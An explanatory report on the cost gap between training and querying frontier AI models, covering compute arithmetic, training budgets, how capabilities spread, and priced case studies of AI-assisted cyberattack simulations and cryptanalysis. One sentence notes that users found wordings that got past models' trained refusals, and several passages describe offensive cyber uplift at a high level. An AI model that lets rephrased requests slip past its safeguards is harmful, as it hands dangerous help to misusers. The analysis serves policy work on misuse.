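# Training versus querying frontier AI models: barriers to access and the control of misuse

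## How does training a model differ from querying one?

Frontier AI models are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at a given time. They write text and software, interpret images and increasingly work through long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build some of the best known. Building one takes hundreds of millions of dollars or more, a large cluster of specialised chips and expertise that few people have, while using one takes an account and a small payment.

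The cost gap between training and querying a model affects misuse. A person who wants help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon doesn't need to build a model if someone else has built one and sells access to it. The gap also suggests placing controls on the builders, since a few builders are easier to supervise than millions of users and can set the terms of access for everyone else. The strength of both points depends first on what the computers do when a company trains a model and when a customer queries it.

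### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) defines them as the numerical values that specify how an input becomes an output. A large model has hundreds of billions of them. A much smaller program, the inference code, multiplies and adds these numbers in the right order. Seger and colleagues note that outside developers can easily write that program themselves. The weights are therefore the part worth guarding, because anyone who has them can run and alter the model.

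Training produces the model's weights. The developer splits an enormous body of text into tokens, each a word or part of a word, and has the model repeatedly predict the next token. After each batch of predictions, the training code calculates which small change to each weight would have reduced the error, then adjusts the weights accordingly. This continues for trillions of tokens. The developer then trains the model further to favor answers that people rate highly, and finally freezes the weights.

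Querying a model, which engineers call inference, uses its weights without changing them. The machine processes all the user's input tokens in parallel, then generates the output one token at a time, with a new pass through the model for each.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small, specialised dataset. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Release* that it needs little data and computing power compared with the original training. Seger and colleagues put the knowledge required at about the level of a graduate course in machine learning. A person with access to the weights can therefore change how a model behaves for far less than it cost to make.

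### Three ways a model reaches its users

A developer can keep a model inside the company, as DeepMind did with its language model Chinchilla. Only staff query it.

A provider can sell or give away queries to a model while the weights stay on its own machines or a cloud company's. Customers reach the model through an app or an API, an interface that lets their software send requests and receive answers. OpenAI offered GPT-4 and Anthropic offered Claude 2 this way. Every request passes through the provider's systems, so the provider can refuse, record or slow it.

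The remaining option is to publish the weights for anyone to download, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023. Users run open-weight models on their own hardware or on rented machines, where the developer cannot see how they are used. Publication is also irreversible. If a serious flaw turns up later, the developer can issue a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

Developers can also share a model's weights with approved users only, but this does not always stop the weights from spreading. Meta gave the weights of the first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week users had posted the files on several websites.

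Not everyone can run a model whose weights have been published. Solaiman and colleagues calculated that running Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model with 405 billion parameters, takes at least eight data-centre chips at roughly $25,000 each, and twelve at the model's original numerical precision and full input length. Most people who want to use such a model rent the hardware or pay a hosting company per token, much as they would for a closed model.

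### Counting the arithmetic

Two approximations cover most of what follows. Both measure compute, or computing power, in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. They go back to Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a study by researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University of how performance improves with scale:

Training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

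Query compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The factor of 2 arises because each weight requires two operations per token, one to multiply an input by the weight and one to add the product to a running sum. *CWM* (2025), a paper on an open-weight model for research on code generation, explains the increase from 2 to 6 for training. Training also needs a backward pass, which computes how the error depends on each weight and on the inputs to each layer. These two calculations are each about as large as the forward pass, so together they add 4. The textbook chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* derives the same split by differentiating a matrix multiplication. Training therefore takes about three times as much computation per token as querying.

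Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³, or about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An exchange of 2,000 tokens with the same model takes 2 × 10¹¹ × 2,000, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, about 22 billion times less. Agents, which are models that work through a task in many steps and may call on other software, use far more. An agent task of 10 million tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, still about 4.5 million times less than the training run.

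This ratio equals three times the training tokens divided by the query tokens. The number of parameters cancels out because a bigger model increases the compute for training and querying in the same proportion. The ratio therefore depends only on how much text each one processes.

Many recent models send each token through only some of their weights, so both formulas should count only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token. The formulas also ignore attention, which relates each token to the ones before it and takes more compute per token as the text gets longer. In the standard design that Kaplan and colleagues describe, attention increases the compute per token by a fraction equal to the length of the text divided by twelve times the model's width (the count of numbers that represent each token inside the model). For a 100-billion-parameter model with a width of 10,000,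 a text of 120,000 tokens roughly doubles the average compute per token. An agent working with long documents therefore uses more compute than the simple formula suggests, but a factor of two or three is small compared with a ratio in the millions.

### Why one query is cheap and all of them together are not

FLOP counts measure only arithmetic, but a user's bill also depends on how busy the provider keeps its chips. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, considers Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 Nvidia chips. To produce each output token, the rack has to move about 500 gigabytes of weights from memory to the processors. With a single user, moving the weights for 1,000 tokens takes some 870 milliseconds while the arithmetic takes less than one, so the processors sit idle almost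 all the time. With several hundred users, the rack reads the weights once and applies them to everybody's next token. On Epoch AI's idealised numbers, this sharing keeps making the rack more efficient until about 870 people are using it at once.

After calibrating against real hardware, Epoch AI estimates that one such rack can produce around 400,000 output tokens per second for requests of moderate length. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer uses about five thousandths of a second of the rack's capacity, though the user may wait most of a minute for it. Someone who runs downloaded weights for one person gets none of the savings from sharing a rack among many users, which is partly why querying a hosted model is usually cheaper.

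In the worked example, the total computation used for queries exceeds that used for training once users have processed 45 trillion tokens. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or around 5 billion a second, and that the figure has been growing about tenfold a year. If the 100-billion-parameter model served all that traffic, its queries would use as much computation as the training run in two and a half hours. Real traffic is spread over many models of different sizes, so the comparison gives only the order of magnitude, but it shows that a popular model passes this point early in its deployment.

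There is also an economic reason to expect spending on queries to grow with spending on training. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* observes that developers can trade one for the other. For instance, they can train a smaller model for longer, so that each query needs less compute for the same quality. Suppose a company spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on queries. If ten times more training lets it cut query compute tenfold, its total falls from 101 units to 20. At that rate of exchange, total compute is lowest when training and queries use equal amounts. If the rate is moderately different, the best split is uneven, but neither share is vastly larger than the other. The argument assumes that a company can predict demand and can keep making this trade with known methods.

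Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research and development. Research and development includes a great deal of experimentation, and Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research compute at OpenAI and at the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. So at OpenAI, at least, queries very probably use far more compute than any single training run. They need not use more than development as a whole. From press reports about Anthropic's 2025 finances, Epoch AI estimates that the company spent about $4.1 billion on compute for research and development and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers.

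Someone who wants to misuse a model by querying it pays only for their own use. At a worldwide rate of 5 billion tokens a second, an agent task of 10 million tokens equals two thousandths of a second of traffic. A training run, by contrast, occupies a large cluster for a long time, so an outsider has some chance of noticing it.

### How the cost gap became an argument about misuse

The idea of controlling AI at the point of use is older than today's chatbots. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) proposed research into central access licensing. Users would access a capability hosted at a central location, such as a group of secure data centres, and would never receive the underlying code. The provider could limit the speed of use, which might make some large-scale attacks impractical, and could prohibit malicious use in its terms, which would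 give it clear grounds for legal action. They had in mind commercial services for recognising images or judging the sentiment of a text.

Brundage and colleagues raised doubts about the scheme. They warned that an attacker might reconstruct a model by querying it, and asked how well a provider could tell malicious uses from innocent ones. Some workshop participants thought that concentrating power in AI providers was a greater danger than misuse by outsiders. The paper also left open whether there is "enough of a technology gap" to stop people without access from developing the same technology themselves. The scheme would need the cost gap, but in 2018 nobody had established that it existed.

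Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) observed in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to create, while using a trained one is "vastly cheaper". They concluded that far more people and groups would have the resources to misuse a frontier model than to create one. They define a frontier model more narrowly than usual, as a highly capable general-purpose model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. Development costs have risen since, so their point about the expense of creating a model is now stronger.

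Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to step in during development, at release and afterwards, and did not conclude that controlling queries would be enough. The passage comes from a discussion of how quickly models spread that goes on to cover publication of the weights, theft, and imitation by competitors, who at that time commonly matched a newly announced result within one or two years.

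### What the inference assumes

The inference is hard to dispute as a statement about budgets, because a ratio of several million would still be large even if every number behind it contained serious errors. Conclusions about danger, or about where to place controls, require several more assumptions.

Training costs limit misuse only if they stay high for models capable of the harm in question, which may be some way below the best available. The best models keep improving, while the cost of matching any earlier one falls. Seger and colleagues cite estimates that training GPT-3, the most powerful model of its kind in mid-2020, cost at least $4.6 million at the time, and that an equally capable model could be trained for $450,000 by September 2022. If a two-year-old model is enough for some harmful purpose, more groups can afford to train one than can afford to train the newest model.

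Whether querying is cheap enough for misuse depends on the harmful task. A short answer takes little money or compute. A project that needs a thousand agent tasks of 10 million tokens each uses only about 4,500 times less compute than the example training run, and it may require a model or level of access that costs more than the standard one. Prices could also rise, as Epoch AI expects access to frontier capabilities to become more expensive if demand keeps outpacing the supply of chips.

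Money may never have been the obstacle to misuse. Anderljung and colleagues wrote about who has the resources to misuse a model, but a person with those resources can still lack the skill, the materials or the wish to do harm. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to increase the number of potential attackers by replacing human labour and expertise. This is a claim about uplift, or how much more a person can do with a model than without it, and only tests of people and models can settle it. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues judged that the models then in use did not yet appear to have capabilities dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety.

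A model accessed through an account also comes with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop it from helping with dangerous requests. A user can therefore misuse the model cheaply only if those safeguards fail often enough or the request looks harmless. Both happen. Anderljung and colleagues describe users who found wordings that got past a model's trained refusals, and note that the harm in a request may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see. For example, a company and a propagandist could use the same paragraph of marketing copy.

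Using the provider as a point of control also requires that misusers have no equally good model to turn to, a condition that the inference about misuse does not need. Control over queries stops being effective if the weights leak, someone steals them, a competitor publishes a comparable model, or an outsider can build a close enough copy from the model's answers.

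## What does it take to build a frontier model?

Building a frontier model takes chips, electricity, data, skilled staff and enough money to pay for experiments that fail. Most published cost figures cover only the chips and electricity for the final training run, which produces the released model. Outsiders can estimate this cost fairly well if they know how much computation the run used. But at the three companies with usable figures, the final run accounted for less than a quarter of spending on computing for research and development.

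### The final training run

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates the cost of the final training runs of 41 models, each among the top ten by training compute when it was released. Costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. The most expensive model was GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at about $40 million. Google's Gemini Ultra was next, at $30 million.

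These are amortised costs, which include only the value that the hardware loses during the run. Cottier and colleagues assumed that chips lose about 28% of their value each year as better ones are released, so a run that uses a cluster for three months is charged roughly 8% of the cluster's initial value. The hardware that trained GPT-4 cost an estimated $800 million to buy, twenty times the amortised figure. It remained useful afterwards, but someone had to buy it first. A newcomer can rent chips instead, but cost estimates based on cloud rental prices were about twice the amortised estimates on average.

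AI chips made up 44% of the average final training run's cost, other server components 29%, the network linking the servers 17% and energy 9%. For GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and OPT-175B (Meta's attempt to replicate GPT-3), Cottier and colleagues also counted earlier experiments and the pay of researchers and engineers. With these included, hardware made up 47–64% of the total, staff pay (including company shares) 29–49%, and energy only 2–6%. GPT-4's hardware cost was under $40 million for the final run and $90 million for the whole project.

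Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a large model, but a developer needs a site that supplies enough of it. Grid connections and permits can therefore hold up a company that could easily pay its electricity bill. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), Cottier and colleagues estimated that training Gemini Ultra required 35 megawatts. OpenAI's total capacity, which also serves its customers, grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to figures that Epoch AI collected.

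Data is the part outsiders know least about. Cottier and colleagues left out what developers pay to acquire it, so their totals are too low by an unknown amount. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the growth of training datasets at about 2.5 times a year. Some data costs are counted under computing, because developers use existing models to generate training text.

### Budgets in 2026

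Epoch AI's table of training costs, which uses the amortised method and 2023 dollars, lists Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) at $50 million and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) at $500 million. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and in mid-2026 Epoch AI still listed it as the largest known training run.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in April 2024 that developers would probably spend close to a billion dollars on a single training run that year. Cottier and colleagues' trend implied that the first billion-dollar run would come at the start of 2027. If costs had grown 2.4 times a year from Grok 4, the record would have reached a billion dollars in spring 2026, but the public data do not show a run of that size. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026, and the most expensive run in them cost only about ten times as much as GPT-4's.

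Secrecy is one possible reason. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI) notes that frontier companies have stopped reporting how many parameters their models have, so outsiders must estimate training compute from other evidence. Nobody outside the companies can reliably say how much the newest models cost to train, and $500 million is best read as a minimum cost for the most expensive training run to date.

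Company budgets are better documented. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also calculated that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. These figures include the cost of serving customers. If OpenAI uses half its compute for research and development, as it did in 2025, that half will cost about $25 billion.

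A newcomer would struggle to match these budgets without customers. In *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, Forlini (2026) reports from the prospectus for the company's stock market listing that its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, about twice the $5.6 billion it spent on compute. Anthropic had also committed to spending between $542 billion and $567 billion on future compute and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion.

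OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a company can reach the frontier with rented hardware, but renting enough of it is difficult. Anthropic's main suppliers are Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also develop AI, and Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), the largest cloud companies expected to make nearly $700 billion of AI-related capital investments in 2026, and even that was too little to meet demand.

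### What the experiments cost

*Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares the cost of final runs with the rest of what companies spend on research computing, which goes to trials at various scales, data generation, basic research and models that are never released. Companies rarely publish such figures, but the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed theirs when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu took a year of each company's spending and estimated the cost of the final runs for models it released over a year that began one quarter later, since developers pay for computing some months before a launch. For OpenAI, they used an earlier Epoch AI estimate.

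| Company and period | Research compute | Share for final runs | Implied cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |
| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |

To turn a model's training compute into dollars, Denain and Wu used this formula:

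Cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips wait for data from memory and from one another. The factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. An Nvidia H800, the chip that Denain and Wu assumed, has a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At 25% utilisation it performs about 8.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP an hour, so the training run needs 10.1 million chip-hours. A cluster of 10,000 chips would finish in six weeks. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $23 million.

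Denain and Wu considered utilisation of 15% to 35% and prices of $1.50 to $3.00. Across those ranges, the same run would cost between $11 million and $51 million. Training with less precise numbers is cheaper because the chip handles them faster. For a model trained that way, Denain and Wu used a peak of 1.513 × 10¹⁵, which at the central values would cut the example's cost to about $15 million.

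The whole research programme costs far more than $23 million. If that sum is 22.6% of spending on research compute, as at MiniMax, the total is about $100 million, and if it is 9.6%, as at OpenAI, the total is about $240 million, excluding salaries in both cases. The example uses less than half of GPT-4's estimated training compute and about 1/55 of Grok 4's, so it is also well short of the 2026 frontier.

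These shares are rough. MiniMax's depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training cost Denain and Wu could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to about 12%, which is too low because the total still includes spending on Hailuo research. Z.ai's disclosed figure covers computing it bought from others but omits its own hardware. The shares also measure spending, and would differ if measured in FLOP, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a final training run does.

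Even so, the new evidence suggests that exploration takes more compute than Cottier and colleagues allowed for. They assumed that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final run, while Denain and Wu's shares imply 4 to 10 times. Part of the difference arises because Cottier and colleagues looked at single models, whereas a company's research budget also pays for work that never contributes to a released one.

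Developers run these experiments to avoid wasting a much larger sum. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas says a company wants to be sure of its algorithms before it commits to a long run of pretraining, the text-prediction phase of training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shows that a large run can still disappoint. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believed OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. OpenAI then used less compute to pretrain GPT-5 than it had for GPT-4.5, which may be another reason the record for a single run has stood since Grok 4.

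### Expertise

Some of what a developer needs to know is in papers and textbooks. Much of the rest is tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and find hard to write down. Engineers have to keep thousands of chips synchronized even though some fail every day, decide which text to train on, and judge whether an odd result in a small trial will matter at full scale.

The cost formula shows roughly what one such skill is worth. At $2.25 per chip-hour, the example run costs $16 million for a team that achieves 35% utilisation and $38 million for one that achieves 15%. Larger developers face a harder version of the same problem. Anthropic's prospectus describes software that divides the company's work among chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD. Forlini reports that, according to the company, this software took years of significant investment to build.

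The number of people involved has grown but remains small. OpenAI listed 25 contributors to GPT-3 and 284 to GPT-4, and Google listed 941 to Gemini. Most spent only part of their time on the model. Cottier and colleagues assumed a median of 20% for the OpenAI models, which would make GPT-4 the work of about 60 full-time people. The same researchers estimated typical pay at about $330,000 a year, including shares. A rich company could afford many such teams, but few people have trained a model at that scale, and most of them already work for a competitor.

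Money does not fully substitute for knowing what works. Grok 4 was pretrained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers quoted by Transformer suspect that xAI lacked algorithmic improvements that its competitors had found. But xAI is also a counterexample, because it had trained the largest known model within about two years of its founding in 2023.

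Knowledge of what works also leaks more easily than the other parts of the barrier. Denain and Wu list several ways it reaches competitors, including publications, rumours and close study of a finished model's behaviour. A competitor can also train on a leading model's outputs (distillation). Simply learning that something is possible helps, because a team can stop investigating the alternatives. In the example above, a competitor with a complete recipe would need only the $23 million run and could skip the remaining $80 million to $220 million of research computing.

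Companies that follow the leading developers never learn their full training methods, and there is little evidence that what they do learn saves them much research compute. If it did, they should spend a larger share of that compute on final training runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax's share is larger, but Z.ai's is about the same as OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the result inconclusive because it covers only three companies and the margins of error are wide.

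### Why followers pay less

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes two effects of better hardware and algorithms. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less each year. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance each year.

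The cost of matching an existing model can fall while the cost of building the best one rises, because leading companies benefit from the same improvements as everyone else and also have larger budgets. Training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, because companies have spent more and bought better chips. The leaders keep their advantage unless performance reaches a ceiling and extra spending adds little, which lets followers catch up.

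The hardware contribution is modest. Cottier and colleagues' depreciation rate implies that a dollar buys about 38% more computing each year. Algorithms matter more, though nobody knows their contribution precisely:

- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for the yearly factor by which algorithms reduce the compute needed for the same performance.
- *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of 6, but its results run from 1 to 50 depending on which family of models the calculation uses.
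- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, finds 16 to 60 for models from 2023 to 2025. It looks only at the most efficient models of each period and counts improvements made after pretraining. It contrasts this with a factor of about 3 in an earlier study of models up to 2023.

These rates determine how long a follower has to wait. A developer with $10 million for a final training run who wants to match one that cost $500 million, as Grok 4's did, must wait for the cost to fall by a factor of 50. If algorithms cut the compute requirement threefold a year and hardware improves at the rate above, the cost falls about fourfold a year and the wait is two years and nine months. If algorithms cut the requirement sixfold a year instead, the wait is just under two years, and if they cut it sixteenfold, it is about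 fifteen months.

The slower end of the range seems the safer assumption. The cost of matching GPT-3 fell tenfold between 2020 and 2022, or roughly threefold a year, including gains from hardware. Estimates of software progress also rest on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of those assumptions could change the estimates by close to a factor of ten.

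Progress in algorithms may not help everyone equally either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tested individual innovations and found that most of the gains came from switching to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and from better balancing model size and training data. The gains were much larger in big training runs than in small ones. For a run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they might amount to a factor of only 20 over a decade, compared with the 22,000 that an earlier study estimated for the field. This matters little to anyone trying to approach the frontier, because they would be working at a scale where the gains are large. But a yearly rate measured on big models is a poor guide to what a hobbyist can do.

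Epoch AI also suggests that better data may account for much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. A follower can copy an algorithm from a paper, but has to buy, collect or generate the data. If Epoch AI is right, published research may save followers less than the headline rates of algorithmic progress imply, and distillation becomes more valuable to them.

The price of using a model has fallen faster than the cost of training one, by most of these estimates. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the price of a given level of performance has dropped about 13-fold a year since 2023.

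### How many organisations can build one

Epoch AI tracks the computing capacity of five leading frontier developers, all American or American-owned: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI about 600,000. Judging by 2026 budgets, these five are the clearest candidates to train a frontier model.

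Several Chinese firms can also come close to the frontier. Epoch AI counts six leading AI firms in China and reports that their combined AI revenue is about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Yet Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the performance gap between the top American and Chinese models had almost closed. Epoch AI also reports that MiniMax and Z.ai each had total expenses of only a little over $300 million, MiniMax over nine months of 2025 and Z.ai over six.

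About a dozen organisations can therefore build models at or near the frontier. The number depends on how close to the frontier a developer must be, and on whether it includes companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and France's Mistral AI, which had all trained models with more than 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2024. Epoch AI projects around 30 models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, but one developer may release several of them.

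Many more organizations could build something like the best model of 2023. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government-funded laboratory in Abu Dhabi, trained Falcon-180B that year with 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that the run cost about $10 million. Most governments and large companies could afford that, and the same computation costs less now, but they would still have to find the chips and the people.

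## What does it take to use one for a demanding task?

Asking a frontier model a question requires an account, a connection from a country the provider serves and usually a means of payment. Anyone who can describe a problem in writing has enough skill to begin. These requirements hardly change for harder problems, but harder problems take more tokens and more failed attempts, and someone has to tell the good results from the bad ones. In 2026, published attempts at difficult tasks in cybersecurity and cryptography cost from about £65 to about $100,000 in queries. Some also needed several hundred thousand dollars' worth of ordinary computing.

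### Subscriptions and token prices

Providers sell access mainly by subscription or through an API. A subscription gives a person a limited amount of use for a fixed monthly fee. An API customer pays by the token, usually at a higher rate for text the model writes than for text it reads. Some products combine a subscription with usage charges. According to Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, Cognition offers a free tier and a $20-a-month Pro plan for its coding agent Devin, and charges for additional usage.

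Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) gives a rough guide to the price of tokens from a top model. One project it describes produced a billion output tokens and cost about $100,000 in API use. That is about $100 per million output tokens, including the cost of everything the model read. At that rate, a 2,000-token answer costs 20 cents.

Prices are also falling quickly. Roodman estimates that the price of a given level of performance has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, which means it halves about every three months. If that rate continued, a result that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two years.

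The estimate applies only to tasks that some model can already do. Anthropic writes that a year before its cryptography results, language models could not break even the most basic ciphers, so no budget would have produced those results then. A cheap model that matches an expensive one on a familiar test may also fall well behind on a harder one. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (September 2026) presented a coding model that scored 50.0% on the company's own benchmark, FrontierCode 1.1, compared with 50.9% for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and 53.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. SWE-2 cost 64% less to run than Fable 5.1 and about a quarter as much as Astra. But on Terminal-Bench 4, which tests command-line work, SWE-2 scored 27.3% and Astra 57.9%.

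The next month, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) introduced larger tasks and stricter marking. The score of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell to 23.9%, while Astra's fell only to 42.8%. This result is fairly convincing because Cognition had an incentive to present its own model favourably. People with demanding tasks will often have to pay for one of the best models, so cheaper access to last year's capabilities will not help them much.

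### From tokens to finished tasks

The cost of running an agent grows faster than the number of steps it takes. At each step, the model processes the history of the task so far, including its earlier output and the results of any software it has run. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the history after 100 steps is 200,000 tokens long, but the model has processed about 10 million tokens in total because it repeats the earlier steps each time. Doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that total. Providers can reduce the cost by storing their calculations for text the model has already processed and charging less when that text comes up again.

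Failed attempts add to the cost. If *c* is the price of an attempt, *v* the cost of checking its result and *p* the probability of success, then

Average cost of a successful result = (*c* + *v*) ÷ *p*

Suppose that attempts are independent and that checking catches every failure. A cheap model costs $2 per attempt and succeeds a quarter of the time, while a better one costs $8 and succeeds half the time. If a computer can check results for free, each success costs $8 on average with the cheap model and $16 with the better one. If a person has to spend $50 worth of time on each check, the averages rise to $208 and $116, so the better model becomes cheaper to use and most of the cost is the person's time.

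Cognition's benchmark reports the average spend per attempt at list API prices. This is more useful than a price per token, since models differ in how many tokens they need, but it leaves out the cost of checking the work. Cognition also writes that models still struggle to infer what a user wants, respect unstated constraints and foresee the long-term consequences of their changes, so people have to step in.

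Running attempts in parallel saves time but can cost more than running them one at a time and stopping at the first success, because a user who launches twenty together pays for all of them.

### A simulated network attack for £65

In early 2026, two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), reported the cost of using AI models for one demanding task, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. One attempt cost about £65, and the best model completed about half the steps.

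If an attack achieves its goal only at the last step, completing half the steps is worth much less than half a complete attack. Completing a long attack requires high reliability at each step. If a model succeeded at each step 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would finish all 32 steps in about 19% of attempts. At £65 per attempt, each complete attack would cost about £335 on average. At 90% per step, the model would finish in about 3% of attempts, and the average cost would be about £1,900. Either sum is small for an organisation. But a model that always gets stuck at the same step will never finish, however many attempts it makes.

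A better model solved that problem. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first AI system to complete all 32 steps of the simulation. According to AISI, the best models available two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

The £65 is the price of an attempt in favourable conditions. It excludes the work of finding a target and getting into its network, because AISI's staff told the model to attack and gave it access. The Record reports that AISI deliberately made its test environments simpler and easier to compromise than real ones. AISI judged Mythos capable of attacking at least small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network.

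Defenders can buy the same capabilities at the same price. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* introduces joint advice with the NCSC on using AI to harden systems, investigate threats and automate parts of the response.

### New cryptographic research for $100,000

Anthropic's July 2026 results came from harder and much more expensive work. HAWK is a digital signature scheme, a way of proving that a message or website is genuine. It was a candidate in a US government programme to find schemes that can withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. An Anthropic researcher working with Mythos Preview found an attack that halves its effective key strength. For the smallest version, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a key from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, and nobody had deployed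 HAWK.

Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 in API use, or around $1,700 an hour for a group of agents working together. The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, the mathematical structures HAWK relies on. The researcher mostly gave the agents advice on project management, such as how to keep track of ideas and which software to use to check calculations.

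The agents supplied some of the judgement themselves. One dismissed the central idea as infeasible, but another kept working on it and found that it could work. A person running only one agent might have lost the idea. Extra agents can therefore make up for some missing human expertise, though running them uses more tokens.

The second project concerned the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a cipher that protects much of the world's data. Cryptographers often study weakened versions of a cipher to learn how strong the full one is. Mythos Preview found an attack on a version of AES with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling. The attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the best earlier one, but it is still far too slow to use and does not break the full cipher.

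The person in charge of this project contributed very little cryptography. They built a scaffold, the software that let the model propose hypotheses and test them by experiment, and they persisted when the model was pessimistic. In the first runs, the model repeatedly concluded that there was nothing to find in such a well-studied cipher. The researcher replied that models tend to think the problem is impossible and need a lot of prompting. In response, the model added an instruction to its own setup to search for genuinely new ideas, and made some progress on a 6-round version. The researcher then suggested trying 7 rounds, and over the next three days sent only three more substantive messages, all telling the model to keep aiming for a publishable result.

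Much more human work followed. Two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that the AES attack was correct. Anthropic estimates that they worked several hundred hours, including time spent learning the necessary cryptography and preparing the paper. Cottier and colleagues estimated AI researchers' pay at about $330,000 a year. At that rate, 300 hours would cost roughly $50,000, half as much as the queries. Cryptography experts would presumably have needed less time, but an outsider without such experts would have faced the same delay or had to trust an unchecked result.

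The attack on HAWK was easier to check because the researchers could run it in full on a computer and see whether it worked. The same is true of an attack that Mythos Preview found on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The researchers could pick a random key and confirm within hours that the attack recovered it.

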